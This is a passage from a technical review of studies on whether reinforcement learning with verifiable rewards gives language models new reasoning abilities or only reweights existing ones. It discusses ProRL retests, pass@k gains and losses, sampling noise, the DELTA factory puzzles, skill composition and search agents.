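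Two groups have therefore counted gains and losses separately. Both found more losses than gains, but they drew different conclusions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, who give the example above, concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing successes more reliable and loses access to others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, concluded that it does bring new problems within reach and that the losses hide this. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who devised the pass@k estimator.)

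### ProRL and its retest

ProRL is a training recipe that its developers at Nvidia presented as reaching solutions the base model could not. It starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already writes long chains of thought, and trains it with GRPO for much longer than most studies do. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, and the recipe periodically replaces that copy so that the model can keep changing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument for ProRL, which is that earlier studies stopped reinforcement learning after a few hundred steps, too soon for new reasoning to develop, and that longer training can reach new regions of the solution space.

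Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, retested it in a paper revised in 2026. They tested the base model and the trained model on the same questions, allowing each model 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 per question on science, programming, logic, language or factual knowledge. They sorted the questions into four categories: preservation (both models succeeded at least once), expansion (only the trained model did), shrinkage (only the base model did) and out of support (neither did).

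Version 2 of ProRL preserved 2,388 questions, gained 48 and lost 175, while neither model solved the other 793. In mathematics alone, version 2 gained 9 questions and lost 62. Version 1 had gained 36 and lost 163. The other models in the study also lost more questions than they gained, though for some the difference was small. One 14B model gained 16 and lost 23.

The base model had already solved three quarters of the questions, so about three times as many could be lost as gained. The ratio of 3.6 losses to each gain therefore makes training look more one-sided than it was. Version 2 gained 5.7% of the questions the base model had failed and lost 6.8% of those it had solved. Wu and colleagues warn that a strong base model leaves few questions to discover.

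The totals also leave out the tasks on which ProRL did best. These come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that was part of ProRL's training data. Wu and colleagues focused on puzzles that ProRL's developers had described as hard for the base model, and reported the results as separate curves for version 1.

| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
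|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| One-dimensional patterns | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |

In graph colouring, the model must colour a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. A program can check every connection, so a lucky guess is unlikely to pass. On the hard set, the base model succeeded only occasionally but could solve every puzzle given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning made success nearly certain, so this is a clear case of elicitation. The base model's 100% on family relationships is weaker evidence, because the answer is a word such as "aunt" and a model with 1,024 attempts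 can try all the likely ones.

ProRL kept its lead on the last three puzzles in the table. Boxnet is the best candidate for new learning in the retest, because ProRL's lead there was about 15 points at both 2,048 and 16,384 attempts. The lead on 20-point graph colouring is less convincing, because the base model climbed from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096 and would probably have caught up soon.

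Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for such leads. One is that the trained model has learned the answer format. The base model often broke the format rules, so the researchers clarified the instructions and repaired its answers before marking them. The gap on Boxnet remained after those repairs, though some formatting failures may have gone uncorrected. The other explanation is that the base model can carry out each step but seldom completes all of them in one attempt, and that rewards make it do so more reliably. If so, training brought the full solution into the accessible support without teaching any of its parts.

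It also makes sense that the lasting leads appear on unusual puzzles. In controlled experiments from 2025, the paper *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

The base model's curves look irregular at the largest budgets. Its coverage on 20-point graph colouring rose from 41% to 76% when the attempts doubled from 1,024 to 2,048. If every puzzle were equally hard, the second 1,024 attempts should on average solve 41% of the remaining 59%, for a total of about 65%. If the puzzles differ in difficulty, the expected total is lower. Either the jump was luck or the conditions differed between batches, so the exact number of attempts the base model needs to catch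 up is uncertain.

Shorter responses explain some of ProRL's advantage at one attempt. On the mathematics benchmarks, its responses averaged 6,479 tokens, compared with 10,422 for the base model. Yang tested version 2 on physics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and found that its whole gain came from finishing within the limit. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, so response length affects their comparison less.

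They also measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by stronger models. On OlympiadBench questions that only ProRL had solved, solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 had a perplexity of 1.65 under the base model and 1.38 under ProRL. On questions that neither model solved, perplexity under the base model was 5.98. The gained questions seem to be ones whose solutions were already fairly probable under the base model. But there are only a handful of these questions, and average perplexity can hide a low probability on a single decisive step.

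### Two kinds of training on the same problems

The losses might have been an unavoidable result of fine-tuning, so Wu and colleagues compared two methods. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO, the GRPO variant used to train the 32B model in the previous section. They then counted the questions gained and lost at 256 attempts per question.

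| Benchmark | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | DAPO: gained | DAPO: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

Supervised fine-tuning kept or raised total coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four and raised it slightly on the two AIME sets. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% vs. 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% vs. 55.1%).

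So a model can gain coverage from these problems, but only supervised fine-tuning had written solutions to learn from. The result fits the earlier evidence that distillation can extend coverage, but it is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning could do so with a different training setup.

### Why pass@256 can fall while a model learns

Chen and colleagues trained the same base model on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The model attempted each problem eight times per epoch. If one of the eight attempts is right, a simple estimate of the model's success rate on that problem is 1/8. At that rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The problem's pass@256 is already practically 100%, so more training on it can raise pass@1 but not pass@256.

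The same training can lower pass@256 on other problems. Each update favours the solutions the model already samples most often, and because all problems share one set of weights, rare solutions to other problems may become rarer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the result polarisation, because success rates move towards 100% on some problems and fall on others. Chen and colleagues call training past the useful point "overtraining". They argue that ordinary RLVR lowers pass@256 whether or not the model learns anything new, so a lower average pass@256 cannot show that it learned nothing.

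Between epochs 5 and 20 of their training run, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Meanwhile, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%. The model became more reliable on the problems it was trained on, with almost no benefit on new ones.

Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided only part of the loss in coverage. The base model's average pass@256 on these two benchmarks was 79.7%, and about half of the total fall from there came in the first five epochs. Over the same epochs, the model became much more reliable, with pass@1 rising from about 26% to 37%.

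The argument is a valid objection to Yue and colleagues' inference that falling coverage means no new reasoning was learned. But Chen and colleagues also state that updates on problems with at least one observed success "cannot expand the reasoning boundary". Their calculation establishes this only for the problem being practised. If practice on one problem can damage performance on another through shared weights, it could also improve it. The argument also shows only that a falling average could hide new learning, not that any took place.

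### Training on problems with no observed success

To look for direct evidence of new learning, Chen and colleagues ran several versions of the training, each updating the model only on problems it solved a given number of times in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of the hard benchmarks they tested. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

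"No successes" here means none in eight attempts, which is a very loose test of whether the model can solve a problem. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, yet it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this group includes many problems the model could already solve.

In standard GRPO, a group of eight wrong answers has no effect on the model. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so the model learned to avoid all eight. It never received a reward for a right answer in these runs.

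Yao and colleagues' analysis of such updates explains why this could still raise coverage. Lowering the probability of one choice raises the others in proportion to the probability they already have. When a model's most common wrong answers become less likely, it therefore uses its less common approaches more often, and some of those will be right. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions a model solves within 256 attempts, but because this mechanism is close to pure reweighting, the result gives little reason to think that the model learned a new method.

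The size of the effect is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that gives about two thirds of its weight to problems with no successes, and they ran each method they tested once. On AIME 2025, theirs raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, its result was within half a point of the base model's.

### How much of the change is sampling noise

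Chen and colleagues also followed individual questions through ordinary training, using AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of the questions. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but by epoch 20 it solved only 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 questions that the base model could solve.

| | Wu and colleagues, ProRL version 2 | Chen and colleagues, epoch 20 |
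|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question | 2,048 or 8,192 | 256 |
| Gained | 48 | 38 |
| Lost | 175 | 152 |
| Share of base failures gained | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| Share of base successes lost | 6.8% | 21.4% |

Some of these changes would have appeared without any training. If a model solves a problem 0.3% of the time, it has a 46% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. Across two sets of 256 attempts by the same unchanged model, the problem will look gained about a quarter of the time and lost about a quarter of the time. This noise remains in larger samples but affects problems that the model solves more rarely, such as those it solves about 0.01% of the time when the sample is 8,192 attempts.

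A count of zero is therefore compatible with a range of success rates. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. The same formula gives an upper limit of 1.2% after 256 failures. A problem that moves from "never solved" to "solved" in Chen and colleagues' data may have started with a success rate high enough for reinforcement learning to improve easily.

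The obvious control is to sample the base model a second time and count how many questions it gains and loses against itself. Neither group reports doing this, though Wu and colleagues mention the problem as a limitation and Chen and colleagues use a statistical test instead. Yang's checks suggest that a fresh sample can matter a lot. With 56 more attempts, the base model solved 87 of 121 physics problems that had at first looked like gains.

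Even without the control, the published numbers show that the excess of losses is not noise. Two samples from an unchanged model should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL version 2 gained 48 questions and lost 175, and Chen and colleagues' run gained 38 and lost 152. Chance would produce imbalances this large far less than once in a billion trials.

However, a real drop in the number of solved questions may not mean that the model lost reasoning ability. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and found that ProRL's final answers were much less varied than the base model's. Most of the benchmarks check only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as solving the question, and a model with less varied answers makes fewer lucky guesses.

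Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied losses on Countdown, where guessing is harder. The model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and a program checks the whole expression. Zhou and Li took 33 problems that a 3B model had stopped solving during training and drew up to 2,048 new samples for each. They recovered none of these problems but all 33 matched comparison problems within 64 samples, so the losses were not noise.

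The model may still have had the ability, though. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation of solutions that the model now rarely started, its completion rate for them rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. In those cases, training had mostly stopped the model from starting solutions that it could still complete.

The gains are much harder to separate from noise. A false gain occurs when the base model fails a question in one batch of attempts but would have solved it in a second. Doubling the base model's attempts adds exactly these questions to its total, so the expected number of false gains is the number of extra questions it solves when its attempts double.

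By this measure, noise could account for nearly all the gains that remained at the end of Chen and colleagues' run. In their tables, the base model solves about 38 more questions with 256 attempts than with 128 (23 from OlympiadBench, 12 from Minerva and 3 from AIME), which equals the number of gains at epoch 20. The match is partly a coincidence, because doubling again to 512 attempts would probably add slightly fewer questions. The 70 gains at epoch 2 are well above the estimate, so early training probably raised the success rate on some questions.

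The same estimate applies to Wu and colleagues' comparison of training methods, which used the same base model and found almost the same base coverage on OlympiadBench. Noise alone could produce about 23 gains there. DAPO gained 25 questions and supervised fine-tuning gained 49, so only the supervised model shows clear evidence of reaching new questions. On Boxnet, doubling the base model's attempts to 16,384 raised its coverage by little more than one point, so ProRL's 15-point lead there is too large to be sampling noise of this kind.

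In their own test, Chen and colleagues count the successes on each newly solved question. If training changed nothing, each success is equally likely to fall in either of the two sets of 256 attempts, so the chance that all of them fall in the later set is about 25% for two successes and 3% for five. They therefore treat gains with five or more successes as unlikely to be noise. Only 3 of the 70 gains at epoch 2 pass this test, and only 3 of the 38 at epoch 20.

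With hundreds of questions, a few gains of this size could be luck. Noise should produce as many large losses as large gains, so the losses are a useful comparison. At epoch 20, the model had lost 32 questions that the base model had solved at least five times, and it had made 3 gains of the same size. One of those three had at least ten successes, which would be very surprising if it were noise, so it is probably a real improvement.

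Chen and colleagues also point to 68 questions that the trained model solved at two or more checkpoints in a row, and argue that a single lucky sample is unlikely to explain them. But they compared every checkpoint with the same set of base-model attempts, so a question the base model missed through bad luck can look gained at several checkpoints. If the success rate on such a question stays at 0.3% throughout training, the question still has about a 73% chance of being solved at at least two consecutive checkpoints out of six. A second set of base-model attempts would have caught many of these cases.

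Differences in scoring can switch as many questions between solved and unsolved as training does. In Chen and colleagues' main results, the base model has a pass@256 of 78.5% on OlympiadBench, or about 530 questions, but their counts of gains and losses start from 481 solvable questions. On Minerva, they report 80.9% for the base model, while Wu and colleagues report 63.2% for the same model, a difference of about 48 questions. For their main results, Chen and colleagues accept a response if any of its boxed answers is right, which probably explains much of the Minerva gap. Comparisons within one scoring system are still meaningful, but a question that is "never solved" under one system may be solved under another.

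### Does longer training bring coverage back?

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into an exploitation stage and a later exploration stage. They argue that early training narrows coverage and that prolonged training can widen it. If they are right, researchers who report shrinkage stopped during the first stage, while ProRL reached the second.

Their explanation follows the probability of each choice the model could make. The model turns a score for each choice, called a logit, into a probability. If choice *v* has probability π(v) and average advantage A(v), the expected change in its logit is

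η · π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)]

where η is the learning rate and the sum covers all the other choices *u*. The factor π(v) at the front means that a rare choice hardly changes, however good it is, because the model seldom tries it.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with three choices: a common one that earns a moderate reward, a rare one that earns a higher reward, and a common one that earns nothing. At first, the moderate choice displaces the unrewarded one, and the rare choice stays rare. Once the moderate choice dominates, the average reward is close to the reward for that choice. When the model then happens to sample the rare choice, that choice scores above average and the moderate one scores below it, so probability starts to shift to the rare choice.

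This second stage requires the rare choice to get a higher reward than the common one, but RLVR gives every right answer the same reward. If a familiar method always solves a problem, an unfamiliar method cannot get a higher reward. Yao and colleagues reply that other parts of the algorithm can give right answers different weights. The mechanism is more plausible when the familiar method works only some of the time and the rare one works more often. Even then, it explains how a model comes to prefer a better method it already samples, which is reweighting over a longer period.

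They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported pass@k for the finished models, so their experiments do not show coverage falling and then recovering. Ordinary GRPO matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three mathematics contests but lowered it from 100% to 90.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. A variant that used only below-average answers reached 66.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 46.7% for the base model. Like Chen and colleagues' training on failed problems, it widened coverage by pushing the model away from worse answers.

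During training, Yao and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible next tokens. Entropy collapsed under ordinary GRPO. Under the variant, it fell and then rose, which they take as a sign of preserved diversity. But rising token entropy does not guarantee more varied answers. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average token entropy was 0.52, up from the base model's 0.44, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

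Long runs provide little evidence of a recovery. ProRL version 2, which continued the training, gained 12 more questions than version 1 but also lost 12 more, so the net loss was 127 for both versions. Across the recipes Yang compared, the number of training steps was almost uncorrelated (0.13) with the number of problems that a trained model solved reliably but its base model failed in all eight attempts. Yang found three such problems for ProRL version 2 and none in the opposite direction, but three is too few to establish a trend.

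Shorter runs show coverage falling late in training. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5B model through 300 steps of DAPO. On OlympiadBench, gained questions fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while lost questions rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose briefly above its starting level and then fell below it. Supporters of the two-stage account could answer that 300 steps covers only the first stage.

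Zhou and Li found the stages in the opposite order. They trained a 3B model on Countdown with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Its pass@256 rose from 22.8% to 59.6% in the first 50 steps, then fell to 38.5% by step 275. Much of the early rise probably came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid form. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown a gain of almost 16 points and missed the 21-point fall after the peak.

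## Tasks the base model never solved in sampling

The clearest gains in the retests of ProRL and similar models were small. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger one. The base model failed a whole family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts, and after reinforcement learning it solved them all. Coverage therefore suggests that the model learned something new. But the training first rewarded partly correct programs, so it may have built on abilities the base model already had.

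### A factory game in an invented language

The puzzles belong to DELTA, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a procedure that a model could not carry out before. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols, and the factory must accept or reject the robot according to a rule. The factory's working parts are pullers, which remove the first symbol from the tape and route the robot according to its colour, and painters, which add a symbol to the end. Sun and colleagues wrote a small text language for these parts, so that a model can submit a factory as a program and a checker can run it on test tapes.

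They argue that these tasks were new to every model. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, the text language is new, and the researchers wrote their own puzzles instead of copying the game's. Their claim that the puzzles need strategies unlike those of ordinary programming is less convincing. As they note, a factory resembles a finite-state automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. Automata are a standard topic in computer science, and the prompt explains the new language in full, with an example. The model had probably been trained on the general method, but not in this language.

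The main experiment used a puzzle family called HAS, in which the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. It used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which already had general training in following instructions.

### Partial credit first, then full solutions

At each training step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles. Sun and colleagues first used the ordinary reward of 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. Training stalled because GRPO gets no training signal from a puzzle when all 16 programs fail.

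They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Partial credit can reward crude solutions. For example, a factory that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is correct.

The successful recipe used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term from earlier research on small networks that memorise their training data and only much later start to generalise. They saw the same pattern on HAS with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family.

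The model was probably earning rewards throughout the long plateau. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 54% of training steps would include at least one full solution among their 768 programs. A single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9, which strongly reinforces it. The success rate should also grow faster as successes become more common. In Yao and colleagues' formula, the push towards a choice is roughly proportional to its probability, so a solution with a probability of 1% gains about 100 times as fast as one at 0.01%. Amplifying a rare success can therefore produce a long flat stretch followed by a jump. Sun and colleagues saw a similar jump on another task, which the base model could sometimes solve, so the shape of the curve does not show that the ability was new.

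The warm-up did not work on PREPEND, a harder family in which the factory must put given symbols at the front of the tape. The partial score rose a little, but the model still produced no full solutions.

### What 128 failures can rule out

The 95% upper limit on the base model's success rate for one puzzle is the rate at which 128 independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 2.3%

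Failing all 128 attempts at one puzzle is compatible with a success rate of one in 50, because a model with that rate would do so about 7.5% of the time.

The 100 test puzzles together provide much stronger evidence. If the researchers sampled each puzzle 128 times, the base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate is below about 0.023%. One puzzle could still have a rate of 2% if the others were close to zero. But the result rules out the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, where the base model solved most of the same problems within a few hundred attempts.

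The sampling result does not rule out a success rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary training would produce one full solution about every 13 steps, which might be too few to learn from. HAS was therefore outside the base model's accessible support at a budget of 128 attempts, and probably at much larger ones, but the model's true success rate on it may not have been zero.

### Likely steps and unlikely solutions

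A model may be able to do every step of a task and still almost never complete it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts (0.5^20), so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 97%, the model will complete the task 54% of the time. A test of single steps would show that an existing skill had become more reliable, while a test of whole solutions would show the model going from no successes to succeeding more than half the time.

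With 768 attempts per training step, training with an all-or-nothing reward would take about 1,400 training steps on average to reach its first success. Partial credit for each correct step would be useful immediately, because some attempts get 13 steps right and others only seven. Partial credit worked on HAS, which suggests that the base model could already write partly correct programs.

A failed answer that Sun and colleagues print supports this interpretation. The puzzle was to detect the sequence blue-red-red-red. The base model correctly planned a machine whose states record how much of the sequence has appeared so far. But its program rejected the robot at the first symbol that did not fit, instead of returning to an earlier state and reading on. It also left out the labels that mark each part as a puller. The trained model used the same plan and got these details right. Its program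 has eight pullers with three exits each, or 24 exits to set, which is close to the 20 steps in the example.

The example assumes independent errors, but the base model made the same error at every state. Perhaps it was missing the idea of going back after a mismatch. Its notes mention staying in the current state as an option, so the idea may not have been wholly absent. One printed failure isn't enough to tell, but Yang's method of searching failed attempts for the decisive step would help. If many of the base model's failed programs contained correct returns to earlier states, training mainly assembled parts the model already had, whereas if none did, training probably supplied a missing idea.

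Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with easier puzzles. All the models practised basic puzzles first. Some then practised REGEX, a pattern-matching family, and went on to master HAS. Others practised COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and asks whether the number is large enough, and made little progress on HAS. The two families were about equally difficult, so the model seems to have needed practice in a related skill. In this version of the experiment, earlier reinforcement learning may have taught some of the skills needed for HAS.

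### Transfer to harder and different problems

The HAS test puzzles were new to the model, so it had learned more than a list of answers. To test how far such learning transfers, Sun and colleagues used another task, BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program to predict the positions of polygons bouncing inside polygonal containers. The base model could already solve some of the basic problems, so these results are about transfer in general, not the skill it had never shown.

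They trained the model on 6,000 basic problems covering features such as rotating containers, gravity and multiple objects. After 300 steps, they tested it on several kinds of new problem.

| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| New combinations of trained features | 60–70% |
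| Qualitatively different motion | Near 0% |

The new combinations included a moving container with gravity, and the base model had solved almost none of them. The qualitatively different problems used special starting conditions that make an object repeat the same path forever. The fine-tuned model had learned methods it could extend and combine, but it did not find a new approach when a problem required one.

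Combining skills was harder in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), the benchmark DELTA builds on, models trained on separate mathematical skills did well on each but usually failed problems that required both. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join two pieces of simulation code, while a mathematical problem may need a new strategy to connect the skills.

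### Learning to combine known skills

Whether combining known steps counts as new learning depends partly on the definition. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, define new skills as strategies that solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing capabilities. They cite research on human learning, which treats a combined skill as new and distinct from its parts. One objection is that nearly every long task combines shorter ones, so this definition could count any large gain in reliability as a new skill.

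Their experiment helps separate the two. They gave meaningless names to 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by removing its vowels or reversing it. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned what each function does. In the second, the researchers hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways. They then tested the copies on functions that had not appeared in second-stage training.

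| Second-stage training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes solutions and trains on the ones that reach the right answer. A model trained this way generalised much less than one trained with reinforcement learning on the same paired problems.

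The model trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. If occasional slips were its only difficulty, it should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. It solved far fewer, so slips cannot explain this failure, although they do explain the one in the 20-step example. Before training on pairs, more than half of the model's failures on triples came from ignoring the combination. After that training, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying single functions.

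This is good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to combine functions, or at least restored that ability. Llama had almost certainly seen nested functions in its original training, but the first stage used about 116,000 examples that each involved one function, which may have trained the model to expect only one. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the related objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that, with a large pretrained model, it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning created a way of combining skills or amplified one from pretraining.

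Training on string functions also raised accuracy on three-number puzzles in the game Countdown from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of the game. This suggests that the model learned something general about combining skills, whether it was new or restored.

Yuan and colleagues also treat a widening gap in pass@k as clear evidence of a new skill. On problems combining five functions, the trained model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. But reweighting can produce the same pattern when the base model very rarely succeeds. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, the gap is 1 point with one attempt and about 90 points with 1,024, and it closes only after tens of thousands of attempts. The widening gap shows that training increased the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, but the comparison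 between training methods is better evidence of what the model learned.

### Shortcuts in a model with known training data

To rule out hidden examples in pretraining, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of 20 letters. Each rule replaces a letter with a string, or that string with the letter. The pretraining data contained chains of these replacements, with one rule applied per step. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit within that limit.

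The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step with a program. They found that the model had learned valid shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". No step in its pretraining data combined rules this way.

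This is a stronger case of new learning than HAS, because the researchers could show what the pretraining data contained and what the trained model added. The base model's score of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly reflects the length limit. With a higher limit, the model might have solved some of these problems the slow way. It also solved a few of the problems just over the limit, so it may occasionally have produced a shortcut itself.

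Models learned the shortcuts sooner and used them more when their pretraining data had often shown several reductions in a row. A control model pretrained on about as many reductions, but in shorter runs, learned far fewer shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds the procedures from what the base model already has.

A repeat of the test used Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The gates had meaningless names so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about logic, and single-step examples taught it their meanings. With 16 attempts each, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits whose step-by-step solutions were too long, while the starting model rarely solved any with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut on seven of nine circuits, though no training problem had demonstrated or required it. This goes beyond repeating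 rewarded answers, although the new shortcut was similar in structure to the trained ones.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no new reasoning patterns in a comparable experiment. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system, using worked solutions that ran forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or in a mixture of both. Forward reasoning suits problems that ask for a result, and backward reasoning suits problems that ask for an unknown starting number. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on longer problems.

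The model that had seen both methods learned which one suited each problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% and did not discover the other. Reinforcement learning improved the methods they knew, as long as the new problems were harder than those in the worked solutions.

The two results are compatible. The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed merge moves the model already made, and the length limit strongly favored merging them, whereas changing from forward to backward reasoning requires a different plan. Training time may matter too, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, while the shortcuts in the artificial language became the main type of move only after about 12,500 iterations.

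Other studies also find that practice in combining skills matters, but they do not show that the model lacked the ability beforehand. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4B model trained on pairs of linked mathematics problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% for a model trained on ordinary problems, which could therefore already solve many of these chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

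The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented Countdown solutions as trees of smaller calculations. Models learned balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and could reuse calculations in tree shapes they had not seen. Some lopsided shapes stayed hard even when they were no deeper than shapes the models had mastered.

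### A curriculum with a teacher's solutions

When a model never succeeds, researchers can also show it solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues did this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), using three rounds of training on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the start of each round, they drew 256 samples per problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, including a check partway through and a brief look at an alternative method. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions, then continued with ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to match its current level.

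Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Across the five models, the trained versions solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base versions had left unsolved, but failed to solve 38 that the base versions had solved.

The teacher supplied only 60 to 103 solutions per model over the three rounds, but reinforcement learning still did not produce the gain alone. The method is partly distillation, which can extend coverage by itself. The main comparison cannot separate the two contributions because it includes no model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning.

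The size of the gain is also uncertain. One of the base models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved 10% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 70%. Such a low score for a larger reasoning model suggests that something in the test set-up, perhaps a limit on response length, made it score below its ability. If so, training could raise coverage by teaching the model to finish sooner or format its answer correctly.

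The problem counts don't fully match the scores either. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark scores imply 11 fewer unsolved problems, while the separate count shows 48 fewer.

### Agents that search for information

Tool use lets a model combine steps in another way, because the result of one search can determine the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured success under limits on both attempts and rounds of tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. Some test questions needed two independent searches, while others needed a sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Mathematics problems without tools served as a control.

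| 100 problems of each kind, 64 attempts each | Base solved | Trained solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

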